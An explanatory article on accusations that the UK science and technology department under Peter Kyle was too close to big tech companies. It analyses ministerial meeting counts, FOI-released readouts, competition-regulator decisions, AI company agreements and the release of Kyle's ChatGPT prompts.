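# Criticism of closeness between the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and big tech

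## The department and the counts of ministers' meetings with technology companies

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the UK ministry responsible for artificial intelligence (AI) policy from February 2023 to July 2026. Two of its tasks were in tension. It promoted the technology industry, by seeking investment and encouraging public services to use AI, and it prepared rules for the same industry, especially on online safety and AI. Peter Kyle ran the department from July 2024, when Labour won the general election, to September 2025. During that time, journalists, peers, MPs and campaigners accused him of being too close to "big tech", a loose term for the largest US technology companies, usually Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

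Liz Kendall succeeded Kyle in September 2025, when he became business secretary. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. According to the UK government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, online safety and telecoms to an enlarged culture department, and science and innovation to an enlarged business department. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake and described DSIT as "a strong supporter of critical UK sectors", praising one of its two tasks. Kyle and Kendall both left the government in the same reshuffle, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026).

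### What ministers have to declare

Most of the evidence about access to Kyle starts from transparency returns, the public lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations and individuals. The Ministerial Code, the rulebook for ministers' conduct, requires departments to publish these lists every quarter. Each entry gives the minister, the date, the person or organisation, and a one-line purpose. The UK government's guidance for departments, *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025), makes the permanent secretary (the department's most senior civil servant) responsible for the quality and punctuality of the data, and each minister responsible for the accuracy of their own entries.

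Departments list civil servants' meetings separately from ministers'. The UK government's *Senior Officials Transparency Guidance* (2024) covers only meetings held by permanent secretaries, directors general and a few kinds of director, so a company can meet the more junior officials who draft a policy without the meeting appearing in these lists. Special advisers, the political appointees who advise ministers, do not have to declare meetings with companies as ministers do.

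### One quarter, counted several ways

Anyone counting meetings from the returns has to make choices that affect the total. DSIT (2025) listed 42 meetings for Kyle between July and September 2024. Twelve of them involved at least one of the five largest companies, if the count includes Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and one row without a company name. The missing name is very likely Google, because Kyle met Apple, Amazon and Meta on the same day for the same stated purpose, and the purpose line mentions Google in some other rows without a name.

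| Date (2024) | Who met Kyle | Stated purpose, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Apple | Introductory: tech and online safety |
| 9 July | No name, probably Google | Introductory: tech and online safety |
| 9 July | Amazon | Introductory: tech and online safety |
| 9 July | Meta | Introductory: tech and online safety |
| 24 July | DeepMind | Introductory: AI opportunities and AI safety |
| 31 July | Roundtable with the Chancellor and 11 companies, investors and lobby groups | Building the UK tech ecosystem |
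| 1 August | Microsoft | Introductory: tech and online safety |
| 5 August | Meta | Riots and online disinformation |
| 5 August | Google/YouTube | Riots and online disinformation |
| 14 August | Roundtable with 19 organisations | AI regulation |
| 3 September | Amazon Web Services | Introductory: tech, competition and online safety |
| 10 September | Microsoft | AI opportunities and digital safety |

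On 5 August Kyle spoke to Meta, Google, TikTok and X about false claims circulating online during that summer's riots. A technology secretary could hardly have avoided those conversations, and they are difficult to see as favours. Without the Meta and Google meetings, the total falls to ten.

The count falls from 12 to eight if the two roundtables are excluded. At the one on 14 August, seven of the 19 organisations were technology companies. The others included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, the universities of Oxford and Southampton, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority. A company has less access to a minister at a roundtable with its regulator and critics than in a private meeting, but it still has some. The count rises from 12 to 14 if "big tech" includes Anthropic and Nvidia, which Kyle met separately in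 August. One quarter's return therefore supports any figure from eight to 14, or from 19% to 33% of Kyle's declared meetings, depending on which meetings and companies are counted.

Adding up several ministers' meetings can also count the same event twice. The roundtable of 14 August, for example, appears under both Kyle and Feryal Clark, then a junior minister in the department. Departments do not always use one row per event, either. DSIT's (2026) return for October to December 2025 has ten rows for Kendall on 26 November, all on the industry's reaction to the Budget, and two of them are for the software company Sage.

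### The published counts

The Guardian's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech* (2025) reported that Kyle had 28 meetings with people representing technology companies or close to the sector between July and December 2024, a figure he himself chose to answer. He met such people nearly 70% more often than his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan, which implies 16 or 17 meetings for her over a comparable half-year. The article does not specify which months of Donelan's tenure it used as the baseline. This matters because new ministers hold a round of first meetings, and seven of the twelve rows in the table above include the word "introductory".

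The Guardian also reported that, apart from five meetings about the riots, almost every meeting was about "investment", "opportunities" or both. But in Kyle's first three months, all eight of his separate meetings with the largest companies that were not about the riots have online safety, digital safety or AI safety in the purpose line. The Guardian's description fits the next quarter much better. On 13 October 2024 alone, according to DSIT (2025), Kyle met Microsoft, Amazon and a third company that the return does not name, each time about investment. Together, the two returns have 18 rows involving the five largest companies. Six of these rows name Meta, but the newspaper counted four meetings with the company, so the journalists probably left out some group meetings.

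A much larger number came from Democracy for Sale, an investigative news outlet. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* put the total for the same six months at 161 meetings, or about six a week. That figure has three parts:

- 90 meetings between ministers from across the government and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft
- 47 meetings between those companies and senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office
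- 24 meetings between ministers and two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition

Google had 46 meetings with ministers and senior officials, more than any other company. The count of 161 meetings covers many ministers and officials but far fewer companies than the Guardian's count of 28, so the two aren't directly comparable. It also has no baseline from the previous government, so it measures how much contact there was but not whether contact grew. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* later described all 161 as meetings with "Big Tech", although they included meetings with the Startup Coalition, which represents young companies.

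The number of meetings appeared to rise in the next quarter. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle and seven companies (Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia) in January to March 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. The return from DSIT (2025) gives the same total of 15 if two rows that mention Google in their purpose lines are counted as Google meetings, and a roundtable and an on-stage talk are left out. The ten is harder to reproduce. Nine rows in the earlier return fit, but several others list only people's names, so the total depends on how those people are matched to companies.

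Eleven of the 15 meetings took place in three short periods. Kyle met four of the companies on 6 to 8 January, just before he launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. He met another four on 10 February, the first day of the AI summit in Paris, and three more in March on a trip to San Francisco. The timing of these events explains much of the rise from ten meetings to 15.

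In Kendall's first full quarter, nine of her 34 rows in the returns (26%) involve one of the five largest companies, by the rule used in the table. Kyle's share was 29% in his first quarter and 10% in his second. These numbers are too small and variable to show that Kyle differed from his successor. The returns also list Kendall's meetings with Universal Music, Sony Music and Elton John about AI and copyright, and with the Trades Union Congress about AI and jobs.

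### Counting who was not in the room

All these totals share the weakness that a technology ministry will meet technology companies anyway, and no one has proposed a correct number of meetings. Comparing the companies' access with that of other groups addresses the critics' complaint more directly.

*Zoned Out* (2026), by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, examines meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, particularly those about AI Growth Zones, the areas the government picked for large new sites. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups on the subject. Ministers met two community groups, both after the government had decided to put a zone in their area. Neither ministers nor civil servants in the top two grades met any environmental organisations. They met 137 businesses, some of them several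 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Spotlight on Corruption sent 40 freedom of information (FOI) requests to 18 public bodies for the study. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body must release information it holds unless an exemption applies.

Data centres use land, power and water, so neighbours and environmental groups have a stake in where they go, and a count of zero meetings with them is difficult to attribute to definitions alone. According to Bot Mutiny, the government replied that it meets companies to secure jobs and local benefits, that it welcomes the views of environmental groups, and that community benefits are considered in the local planning process for most developments. This is only a partial answer, because planning hearings deal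 with a particular site, usually after ministers have settled the national policy. The study is also limited because it covers several departments besides DSIT, and junior officials may have met groups that their seniors did not.

The newest count, which also has the widest scope, is Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026). It found 42 AI-related lobbying contacts in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025, across UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. Part of that growth must reflect AI becoming a political topic, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The campaign group also looked at what lobbyists wanted, but only for the 103 Scottish meetings since 2022. In 63% of those meetings, lobbyists argued for more AI use or infrastructure, and 9% dealt with AI's risks.

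### Complaint and reply

Kyle's critics made two separate complaints, and his defence is much better against one than the other.

A simpler complaint was that Kyle met technology companies too often. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, told the Guardian that he was "unable to defy his friends at Meta and X" over children's safety and the rights of artists. DSIT replied that it made "no apologies" for regular contact with a sector that employs nearly two million people, and it later pointed to £44 billion of AI investment in the past year. A Labour source said that Kyle was evidently working nearly 70% harder than his predecessors, and was also meeting victims, campaigners and academics. Records of ministers' meetings show that in his first six months he met bereaved families twice, had a meeting and a visit with the children's charity NSPCC, and discussed AI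 safety and regulation with the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Kyle responded on 9 July 2025 in *Peter Kyle’s speech at Google Cloud Summit London* (Kyle, 2025). He said of the 70% figure, "to this crime, I plead guilty", and argued that meeting technology companies "is the job", in the same way as meeting regulators or the families of social media's victims. He added that 28 meetings in six months came to "around twice a week", but the rate was about once a week.

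Kyle's fuller argument was that public bodies spend £21 billion a year on technology, and that hospitals, councils and police forces pay the full list price when they negotiate alone. A minister who wants better terms for all of them, he argued, has to meet the suppliers. That is a good reason to hold meetings, but also to keep some distance, because the same minister was helping to write the rules for those suppliers. Kyle said little about this in the speech. He also used it to announce a new agreement with Google.

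Critics also complained that other voices were being crowded out. Tim Flagg, chief executive of UKAI, a trade body for the British AI industry, described "a huge imbalance" between a handful of global companies with direct influence on Downing Street and the thousands of other firms in the sector. "Our voice is not being heard," he told the Guardian. Collins made a similar point about British start-ups. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, welcomed Kyle's interest in technology but said he needed to hear "balanced voices" from other industries. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Democracy for Sale that people in civil society found this government harder to talk to about technology than the last one. After the Spotlight on Corruption study, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah said it was "critically important" that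 communities help to shape AI.

Kyle's returns from July 2024 to March 2025 support Flagg's charge of imbalance, but they also show that smaller British companies were not excluded. They do not mention UKAI, while the Startup Coalition and techUK, whose members include the US giants, both attended ministerial roundtables. Kyle met the security firm Darktrace and the rocket maker Orbex, held a roundtable on the Birmingham technology sector, and in early 2025 met the data-centre company Nscale and the AI video company Synthesia. In the July speech he promised British firms "a fair shot" at public contracts through a new online marketplace, which would help them sell to the government but not be heard on policy.

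### What never reaches the returns

The returns record almost nothing about what was said at each meeting. They list a meeting on 12 September 2024 between Kyle and Tony Blair, the former prime minister, "to discuss DSIT's priorities". Documents that Politico obtained under FOI, and that the Guardian described, show that Blair suggested Kyle meet the Ellison Institute of Technology. Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, funds both that institute and Blair's own. Four days after Kyle met Blair, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, met the Ellison Institute together with the drug company GSK. That meeting may well have been arranged already, but the returns don't show whether it was. The entries for DeepMind on 24 July and Amazon Web Services on 3 September are just as uninformative, and FOI documents later showed that both conversations went beyond introductions.

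Much of ministers' contact with lobbyists is missing from the published meeting records because, as Transparency International UK points out, ministers do not have to report WhatsApp messages, impromptu phone calls or emails from lobbyists. The group gives the example of Palantir, a US data company that lobbied a health minister over WhatsApp about software for GP records. The exchange became public only because a campaign group requested it under freedom of information law.

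The largest known gap in the counts is special advisers' meetings. The Guardian revealed in May 2026 that Varun Chandra, business adviser to Burnham's predecessor Keir Starmer, had held 16 undisclosed meetings with major US technology companies. Transparency International UK confirms that its total includes none of them, and no count based on ministers' returns could have included them. Spotlight on Corruption believes that many meetings about AI Growth Zones are missing for the same reason, because a special adviser, Jade Leung, led the policy. Chandra worked for the prime minister, not Kyle, so his meetings are not evidence about DSIT itself, but there were more of them than Tech.eu counted for Kyle in his busiest quarter with those companies.

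## What was said and agreed with Amazon, Google and the AI companies

Civil servants usually write a summary of a minister's meeting, called a readout, and freedom of information requests have made some of Kyle's readouts public. They contain far more detail than the one-line entries in the transparency returns. However, a readout is one official's summary, not a transcript, and DSIT withheld parts of the material.

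### The call with Amazon Web Services

The most criticised readout covers an online call on 3 September 2024 with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Kyle and Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, spoke to four AWS executives, including the head of the business, Matt Garman.

According to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to an FOI request, the agenda began with Amazon's presence in the UK, an announcement due that autumn, future data centres and public sector use of cloud services. The announcement was very likely the £8 billion AWS investment that the requester had asked about. The final item, marked "if raised", listed seven policy issues, starting with "CMA investigations". The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's independent competition regulator, had two open inquiries involving Amazon. Officials therefore expected that Amazon might raise them, and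 Kyle had a chance to prepare his answer.

The readout is one of five documents in DSIT's *FOI2024-00415* (2024), and Democracy for Sale quoted parts of it. Kyle first "underlined the level of engagement with Amazon whilst in Opposition" and mentioned his visit to Seattle, where the company is based. Garman then asked the two ministers for their views on the CMA. Kyle answered that the CMA was independent, but added that he had already met the regulator and that government ministers and political advisers were in regular contact with it. He then described himself as the "sector's champion" and, in Democracy for Sale's account, said he "would advocate" for Amazon.

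Only "would advocate" is quoted from the readout; "for Amazon" is the news outlet's wording. Kyle, who had just called himself the sector's champion, may have meant that he would speak up for the whole sector. Even if he did, the answer was unwise, because Garman was asking about the body investigating his company. Kyle could have stopped after saying that the CMA was independent.

Rosa Curling, co-director of the legal campaign group Foxglove, said Kyle was "acting as the honourable member for Silicon Valley". DSIT told Democracy for Sale that it would "always act in the public interest", but did not explain what Kyle had offered to do. AWS did not answer the outlet's questions.

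### Did the call affect the regulator?

On 27 September, 24 days after the call, the CMA dropped one of its two Amazon inquiries. The inquiry was into whether Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude AI models, counted as a merger that the CMA could investigate. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and AWS had become Anthropic's primary cloud provider for some of its work.

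Under the Enterprise Act 2002, as it stood in September 2024, a partnership had to pass two main tests before the CMA could treat it as a merger:

- One company had to gain control of the other, for which "material influence" over its business policy was enough.
- The target had to have a UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some type of goods or services in the UK.

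The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that the partnership failed the second test because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the CMA found no market in which the companies' combined share reached 25%. The CMA therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

A minister's advocacy could not have changed Anthropic's turnover. The 25% test leaves more room for judgement, because the CMA can define the goods or services in different ways. It tried several definitions and asked Amazon, Anthropic and other companies for data. The timing also weakens the case for interference. The CMA sent its first enquiry letter on 8 April 2024, when the Conservatives were still in government, and all the company responses cited in the decision date from April to June. In November 2024, the CMA decided that Google's partnership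 with Anthropic also fell outside the merger rules (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024). That is consistent with Anthropic's UK business being too small, although Google also had plenty of access to ministers.

Neither Democracy for Sale nor DSIT's FOI responses describe Kyle raising Amazon's case with the CMA after the call. Critics would need a record of this to show that he acted on his offer. DSIT's *Response* (2025) to a later request confirms that Kyle met the CMA on 16 July 2024, but that was seven weeks before he spoke to Garman.

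### What became of the cloud inquiry

The other inquiry, into the whole UK cloud market, began in October 2023. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* ended on 31 July 2025 with a recommendation to prioritise investigations of AWS and Microsoft under new digital markets powers. These let the CMA give a company "strategic market status" and then impose binding rules on its conduct. The inquiry found that both companies had significant market power, each taking up to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud services. Customers found it hard to leave, partly because of "egress fees", the charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud. The CMA published these findings eleven months after the call, which makes it unlikely that it was protecting Amazon.

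The CMA was gentler when it acted on them. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026), its board announced a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software but none of AWS. For cloud services, it relied on voluntary steps by AWS and Microsoft, which agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for customers who switch, to write this into UK contracts, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

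The board said it treated the two companies differently because Microsoft had made no real progress on its software licences, which make its programs more expensive to run on rival clouds. But it also listed among its considerations the government's "strategic steer" that the CMA should use its digital powers in ways that support growth. The steer is a documented way for ministers to influence the regulator's priorities and, unlike a private promise to a company, it is open to public criticism.

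Some smaller cloud providers had told the inquiry that the largest companies had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, as Tech Policy Press reported in *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. Kyle's critics make a similar complaint.

The voluntary approach has produced some results. By October 2026, AWS and Microsoft had dropped their switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across different clouds and to move systems between providers. It plans another review in spring 2027, and Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) confirms that a full investigation remains possible. In November the CMA was still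 collecting evidence from cloud developers on how easily they can switch, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for deciding whether Microsoft has strategic market status in business software.

### A former Amazon manager takes over the CMA

On 21 January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business who was then running the Natural History Museum. The government's press release, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), described the change as part of its push for growth.

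Officially, Bokkerink resigned and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, accepted. A Sky News report carried in Classic FM's *Chair of UK's competition regulator removed by government* attributed the decision to Reeves and Reynolds. Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025) reported Reeves as saying that Bokkerink had a "different strategic approach" from the government's and had recognised that he should make way for someone who shared its mission. Her account leaves little doubt that the government wanted a change.

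None of these accounts describes DSIT as involved in the appointment, which was the responsibility of the Department for Business and Trade. The Anthropic decision came almost four months before Gurr arrived. Reeves is the only person the accounts connect to both the AWS call, which she was on, and Bokkerink's removal, which she helped to decide on, according to Sky News.

Kyle became involved later, as business secretary, when he chose Gurr as his preferred candidate for permanent chair, according to Tech Policy Press' *Former Amazon boss takes charge of UK antitrust strategy*. The same article cites a Financial Times analysis that the CMA had blocked no mergers during Gurr's time as interim chair, the first such period since 2017. Gurr began a five-year term on 27 February 2026. MPs on the Business and Trade Committee approved him with reservations, as the law firm Macfarlanes reported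 in *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*. He took no part in the board's cloud decision a month later, and the senior independent director, Justin Basini, chaired the discussion. This avoided an obvious conflict of interest but kept the CMA's chair out of one of its largest technology cases.

### The "sense check" from Google DeepMind

Kyle met Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, on 24 July 2024, less than three weeks after the election. About six civil servants joined them for the 25-minute meeting about Labour's plans to use AI in public services, especially health. According to the readout quoted by Democracy for Sale, Hassabis agreed to act as "a 'sense check' from industry" on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. In January 2025 he received a formal advisory role in the government's AI plan.

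Hassabis runs one of the world's leading AI laboratories from London, so a new minister has good reason to consult him about the technology. His advice on using AI in hospitals might save the government from expensive mistakes, although Google could also profit from the contracts.

Legislation is a harder case. The government was then considering a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, including DeepMind's. A company can fairly point out that a draft rule is unworkable, and public consultations exist partly for that purpose. A private arrangement lets one company do so earlier, without its critics or competitors seeing what it recommends. The quoted passage records an offer of influence that Kyle's department was happy to have, but it doesn't show whether officials ever sent Hassabis a draft or whether his comments changed anything.

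### Agreements with Google and the AI developers

Kyle announced an agreement with Google Cloud, Google's rival to AWS, on 9 July 2025. DSIT promoted it as a way to free public services from "ball and chain" contracts for outdated technology, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Kyle promised "much more collaboration" with DeepMind and said Google could invest "hundreds of millions of pounds". DSIT also announced Google would help train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital skills.

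The Stack reported an outcry over how little the government had disclosed about the terms. Some of the commitments were also very loose. For example, the two sides would "explore the potential development of a single platform" for dealing with cybersecurity problems. The Guardian reported that Google would provide some technology for free, and that campaigners considered the deal "dangerously naive".

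Free technology can become expensive once a public body has built its services around it. The CMA's cloud inquiry found that fees and technical differences discourage customers from leaving a provider, which supports this concern about lock-in. But Google is much smaller in the UK cloud market than AWS or Microsoft, so if it won more public contracts, hospitals and councils might gain a real alternative to the two market leaders.

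Kyle defended the agreement by arguing that the public sector should bargain as one large customer instead of thousands of small ones. This reasoning is sound if the customer can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere, but a public partnership with one supplier may weaken that threat. Agreeing to explore a platform also doesn't set a price, so any saving for taxpayers would have to come from later contracts.

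DSIT also signed memorandums of understanding, which are statements of intended cooperation and normally not legally binding, with three AI developers:

| Company | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Using AI to improve online public services; research on AI security and the economy |
| Cohere, a Canadian company | June 2025 | Using AI in the public sector; expanding the company's UK presence |
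| OpenAI | July 2025 | Using AI in public services; possible investment in data centres; sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute |

These memorandums did not commit the government to buying anything, and they were not exclusive, since it signed with three competitors in six months. The companies still gained a public endorsement and regular contact with officials who might later buy their products, which had commercial value. In return, the government received promises of cooperation that it could not enforce. Because the memorandums contain no price or contract, they are weak evidence of favouritism and equally weak evidence for Kyle's claim that dealing with large companies centrally gets taxpayers better value.

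### Matt Clifford's business interests and his move to Anthropic

Critics also worried about people who worked for the government and the industry at the same time. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and technology investor, advised prime ministers Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI and wrote the recommendations behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Democracy for Sale found that he held almost 500 private business interests, mostly in technology and AI, including some in companies that sell software to the NHS.

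An investor in start-ups can easily collect hundreds of small stakes, most of which will never be worth much. But with so many, it would have been difficult for Clifford to avoid conflicts by stepping out of particular discussions, because a plan to spread AI across the economy and the public sector could benefit much of his portfolio at once.

Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious scientific research, much of it involving AI. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to lead its relations with governments outside North America, according to a news report quoted by Penfrat (2026). At first he planned to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She called the Anthropic job a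 "global lobbying role" and said that holding both posts was "a clear conflict of interest".

Clifford resigned from ARIA two days later. Onwurah said that "questions remain" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that MPs wanted to know how officials had cleared the arrangement.

The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied in a letter on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use information from ARIA to favour the company. The department's interim permanent secretary approved these terms.

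McDonald also agreed that Clifford could stay on as chair until 6 November while the government prepared to appoint a successor. The department added stricter conditions for that period. ARIA could not agree partnerships with Anthropic, Clifford could not use his position to help the company's fundraising or publicity, and ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in the safeguards but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handled conflicts of interest.

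Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having someone step out of the room. McDonald did not answer directly, and the officials' decision in August suggests that they considered very few conflicts too serious to manage that way. The board chair of a research funder helps set its direction as well as voting on individual projects, so stepping out of some decisions could not have removed the whole conflict.

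This episode came a year after Kyle left DSIT and just after DSIT was abolished, so it is poor evidence about how he ran the department. Clifford's move also doesn't show that his earlier advice favoured Anthropic, even though DSIT signed its memorandum with the company while he was advising Starmer. Darling (2026) complained in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy* that British start-ups would now have to compete against a well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. Clifford brought Anthropic the contacts and knowledge of government he had built up in public roles, and the safeguards at ARIA covered only one of those roles.

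## Peter Kyle's ChatGPT records and the limits of freedom of information

DSIT released the exact words Kyle typed into OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and the answers he got, whereas the public knows about his meetings mainly through officials' summaries.

### From an interview to a release

In an interview for PoliticsHome's *Tech Secretary Says He Will Take The Flak* (January 2025), Kyle said he often used ChatGPT to find out where an innovation came from and who had developed it, and called it "a very good tutor". He also said he had told officials that he would answer publicly for anything embarrassing that came out of the government's own AI experiments.

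The technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker later recalled in New Scientist that he had read the interview and wondered whether he could obtain the conversations. On 14 January he asked DSIT for Kyle's full ChatGPT history. He argued that it did not matter whether the account was Kyle's own, because Kyle had said publicly that he used it as technology secretary.

DSIT refused the request on 11 February because of the cost, but did not claim that chatbot conversations lay outside freedom of information law. A central government department can refuse a request that would take more than £600 of work, or 24 hours of staff time. DSIT said that a ChatGPT export contains a readable file of the chats and a more technical file of data about the user's activity. Officials would have had to convert the technical file and then separate Kyle's official use from his private use.

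The same letter suggested a narrower request that would fit within the limit: a plain text copy of the prompts and responses Kyle had made as secretary of state. DSIT received a request in exactly those words the same day and released the transcript on 11 March. The technical file must have put the original request over the limit, because officials still had to separate official chats from private ones to answer the narrower one. Few readers would have wanted that file. DSIT deserves some credit for suggesting the wording, since it could have left the journalist to work it out himself.

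### What Kyle asked

The transcript contains seven questions. In one, about policy, Kyle asked why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons. It said businesses knew too little about AI, worried about its cost, lacked skilled staff and had poor data or computer systems. They also doubted that it would pay off, feared legal and ethical problems, resisted change and found few products designed for them. It added that many did not know about government support and most were busy with short-term problems. It then proposed remedies, including grants, training and partnerships with technology companies. It cited no figures or sources.

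Two of Kyle's questions were about publicity. He asked which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience suited to his ministerial role, and the suggestions included the BBC's *The Infinite Monkey Cage* and *The Naked Scientists*. When he asked which had the most listeners, ChatGPT named those two but did not say which of them had more. In the other four, Kyle asked for explanations. Two were about "digital inclusion", which means making sure that everyone has the internet access, devices and skills to take part in digital life. He also asked for an explanation of antimatter for someone without a scientific background, and a short explanation of "quantum".

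*Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025) quotes a government spokesperson who confirmed that Kyle used the technology but said this "does not substitute comprehensive advice he routinely receives from officials".

Kyle had told PoliticsHome that he used ChatGPT to ask about the people and organisations behind an innovation, but none of the seven questions resembles that use. DSIT may have classed those conversations as private, Kyle may have deleted them, or he may have exaggerated how often he asked such questions. Nobody outside the department could check how officials had sorted the conversations in his account. The transcript also has no dates, so readers cannot match a question to a speech or a decision.

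### Why the law covered the chats

Earlier requests for ministers' search histories had failed on the grounds that a search does not produce new information, according to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*. A chatbot, by contrast, writes a new reply to each prompt, and the service usually stores both. The article describes this distinction as confusing, because Google also builds a new page of results for every search.

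A firmer basis is that the Freedom of Information Act covers recorded information in any form, including stored conversations about government work as well as emails. A saved search history about that work might also count, so the older distinction may not last.

Kyle's ownership of the account would not have put the chats outside the Act either, because it also covers information that another person holds on behalf of a public authority. DSIT applied a test from a tribunal case about Newcastle University, which requires an "appropriate connection" between the information and the authority. Kyle's questions about AI adoption had that connection, but his private questions did not. The same problem had arisen more than a decade earlier, when someone requested the emails of Michael Gove, then education secretary, and the education department searched only his official account. Local Government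 Lawyer reported that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, published guidance on private email accounts in December 2011.

New Scientist described the release as a world first and a legal precedent. Tim Turner, a data protection expert, told the magazine, "I'm surprised that you got them." But one department's decision to release its records does not bind any other. No court or tribunal had ruled on the question, and the regulator set a wider rule only later.

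### The requests that followed

Journalists and researchers soon tried the same request elsewhere, mostly without success. Someone used nearly the same words to ask for the chatbot prompts of Ian Diamond, then the National Statistician, and ONS replied in *FOI reference* that he did not use the services. The Scottish Government replied that its ministers did not use such tools for government business. The Home Office said it held nothing, which the ICO accepted as more likely than not in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025).

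On 10 April 2025 DSIT gave two requesters replies that seem to conflict. It told one that no other minister in the department had used ChatGPT in an official capacity. It told the other that it held chatbot records for four junior ministers, but refused the request as "vexatious", a legal term that also covers requests that are too burdensome. Both replies could be true, since the second request also covered other AI systems. A clerical mistake is more likely, because the second refusal suggested narrowing the request to an email with a particular subject line, although the requester had not mentioned any emails.

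Stokel-Walker had asked for DSIT's internal emails and Teams messages about his story, and DSIT refused him in almost identical words. Part of his request was broad, covering everything posted in a Teams chat in the six hours after someone shared the article there. The part covering two days of emails about a single press enquiry was much narrower, so a blanket refusal of it is harder to justify. DSIT also refused a request for the chatbot records of all UK ministers, saying that even checking whether it held them would exceed the cost limit. Stokel-Walker concluded that the government had become "much cagier" about freedom of information, particularly where AI was involved.

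The regulator, the ICO, clarified its position in May 2026 when it announced new guidance in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). Most of the guidance deals with the growing number of requests that people write with AI, but the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* also covers AI use by public bodies. If staff use AI for work, the Act applies to their prompts as well as the answers. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. Staff should also move official material into the organisation's own records system, and an authority cannot withhold an AI answer merely because it is wrong. These rules support DSIT's approach to Kyle's transcript, but they are little help if a minister has already deleted the chats.

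### What the prompts reveal about Kyle

Some coverage presented the transcript as evidence that Kyle depended on a commercial product for policy. The Independent reported that he had "turned to ChatGPT for policy advice". One of his seven questions was about policy, and in it he asked about the causes of a problem, not what the government should do about it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* that the logs can't show how much weight Kyle gave the answers. Kyle might have asked out of curiosity and then consulted his officials, or he might have based decisions on what he read. Willison thought a technology secretary who didn't explore such tools would be guilty of a "dereliction of duty". To show that Kyle relied on ChatGPT, critics would need a policy or speech that followed its answer, and none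 of the coverage identified one.

The answers varied in quality. Physicist Peter Knight of Imperial College London told New Scientist that the explanation of "quantum" was "surprisingly good", and Cristian Bonato, a physicist at Heriot-Watt University, said it was "not bad at all". Willison was not surprised, because chatbots are reliable on terms with settled meanings. He was much more critical of the question about small businesses. At best, he expected a rough average of what people had published before the model's training data ended, which he put at September 2023. He would have asked it to suggest people to interview, or to search for recent studies. The released answer supports his criticism, since most of its ten reasons could apply to small firms in any rich country. It would have been acceptable preparation for a conversation with officials, but a poor substitute for one.

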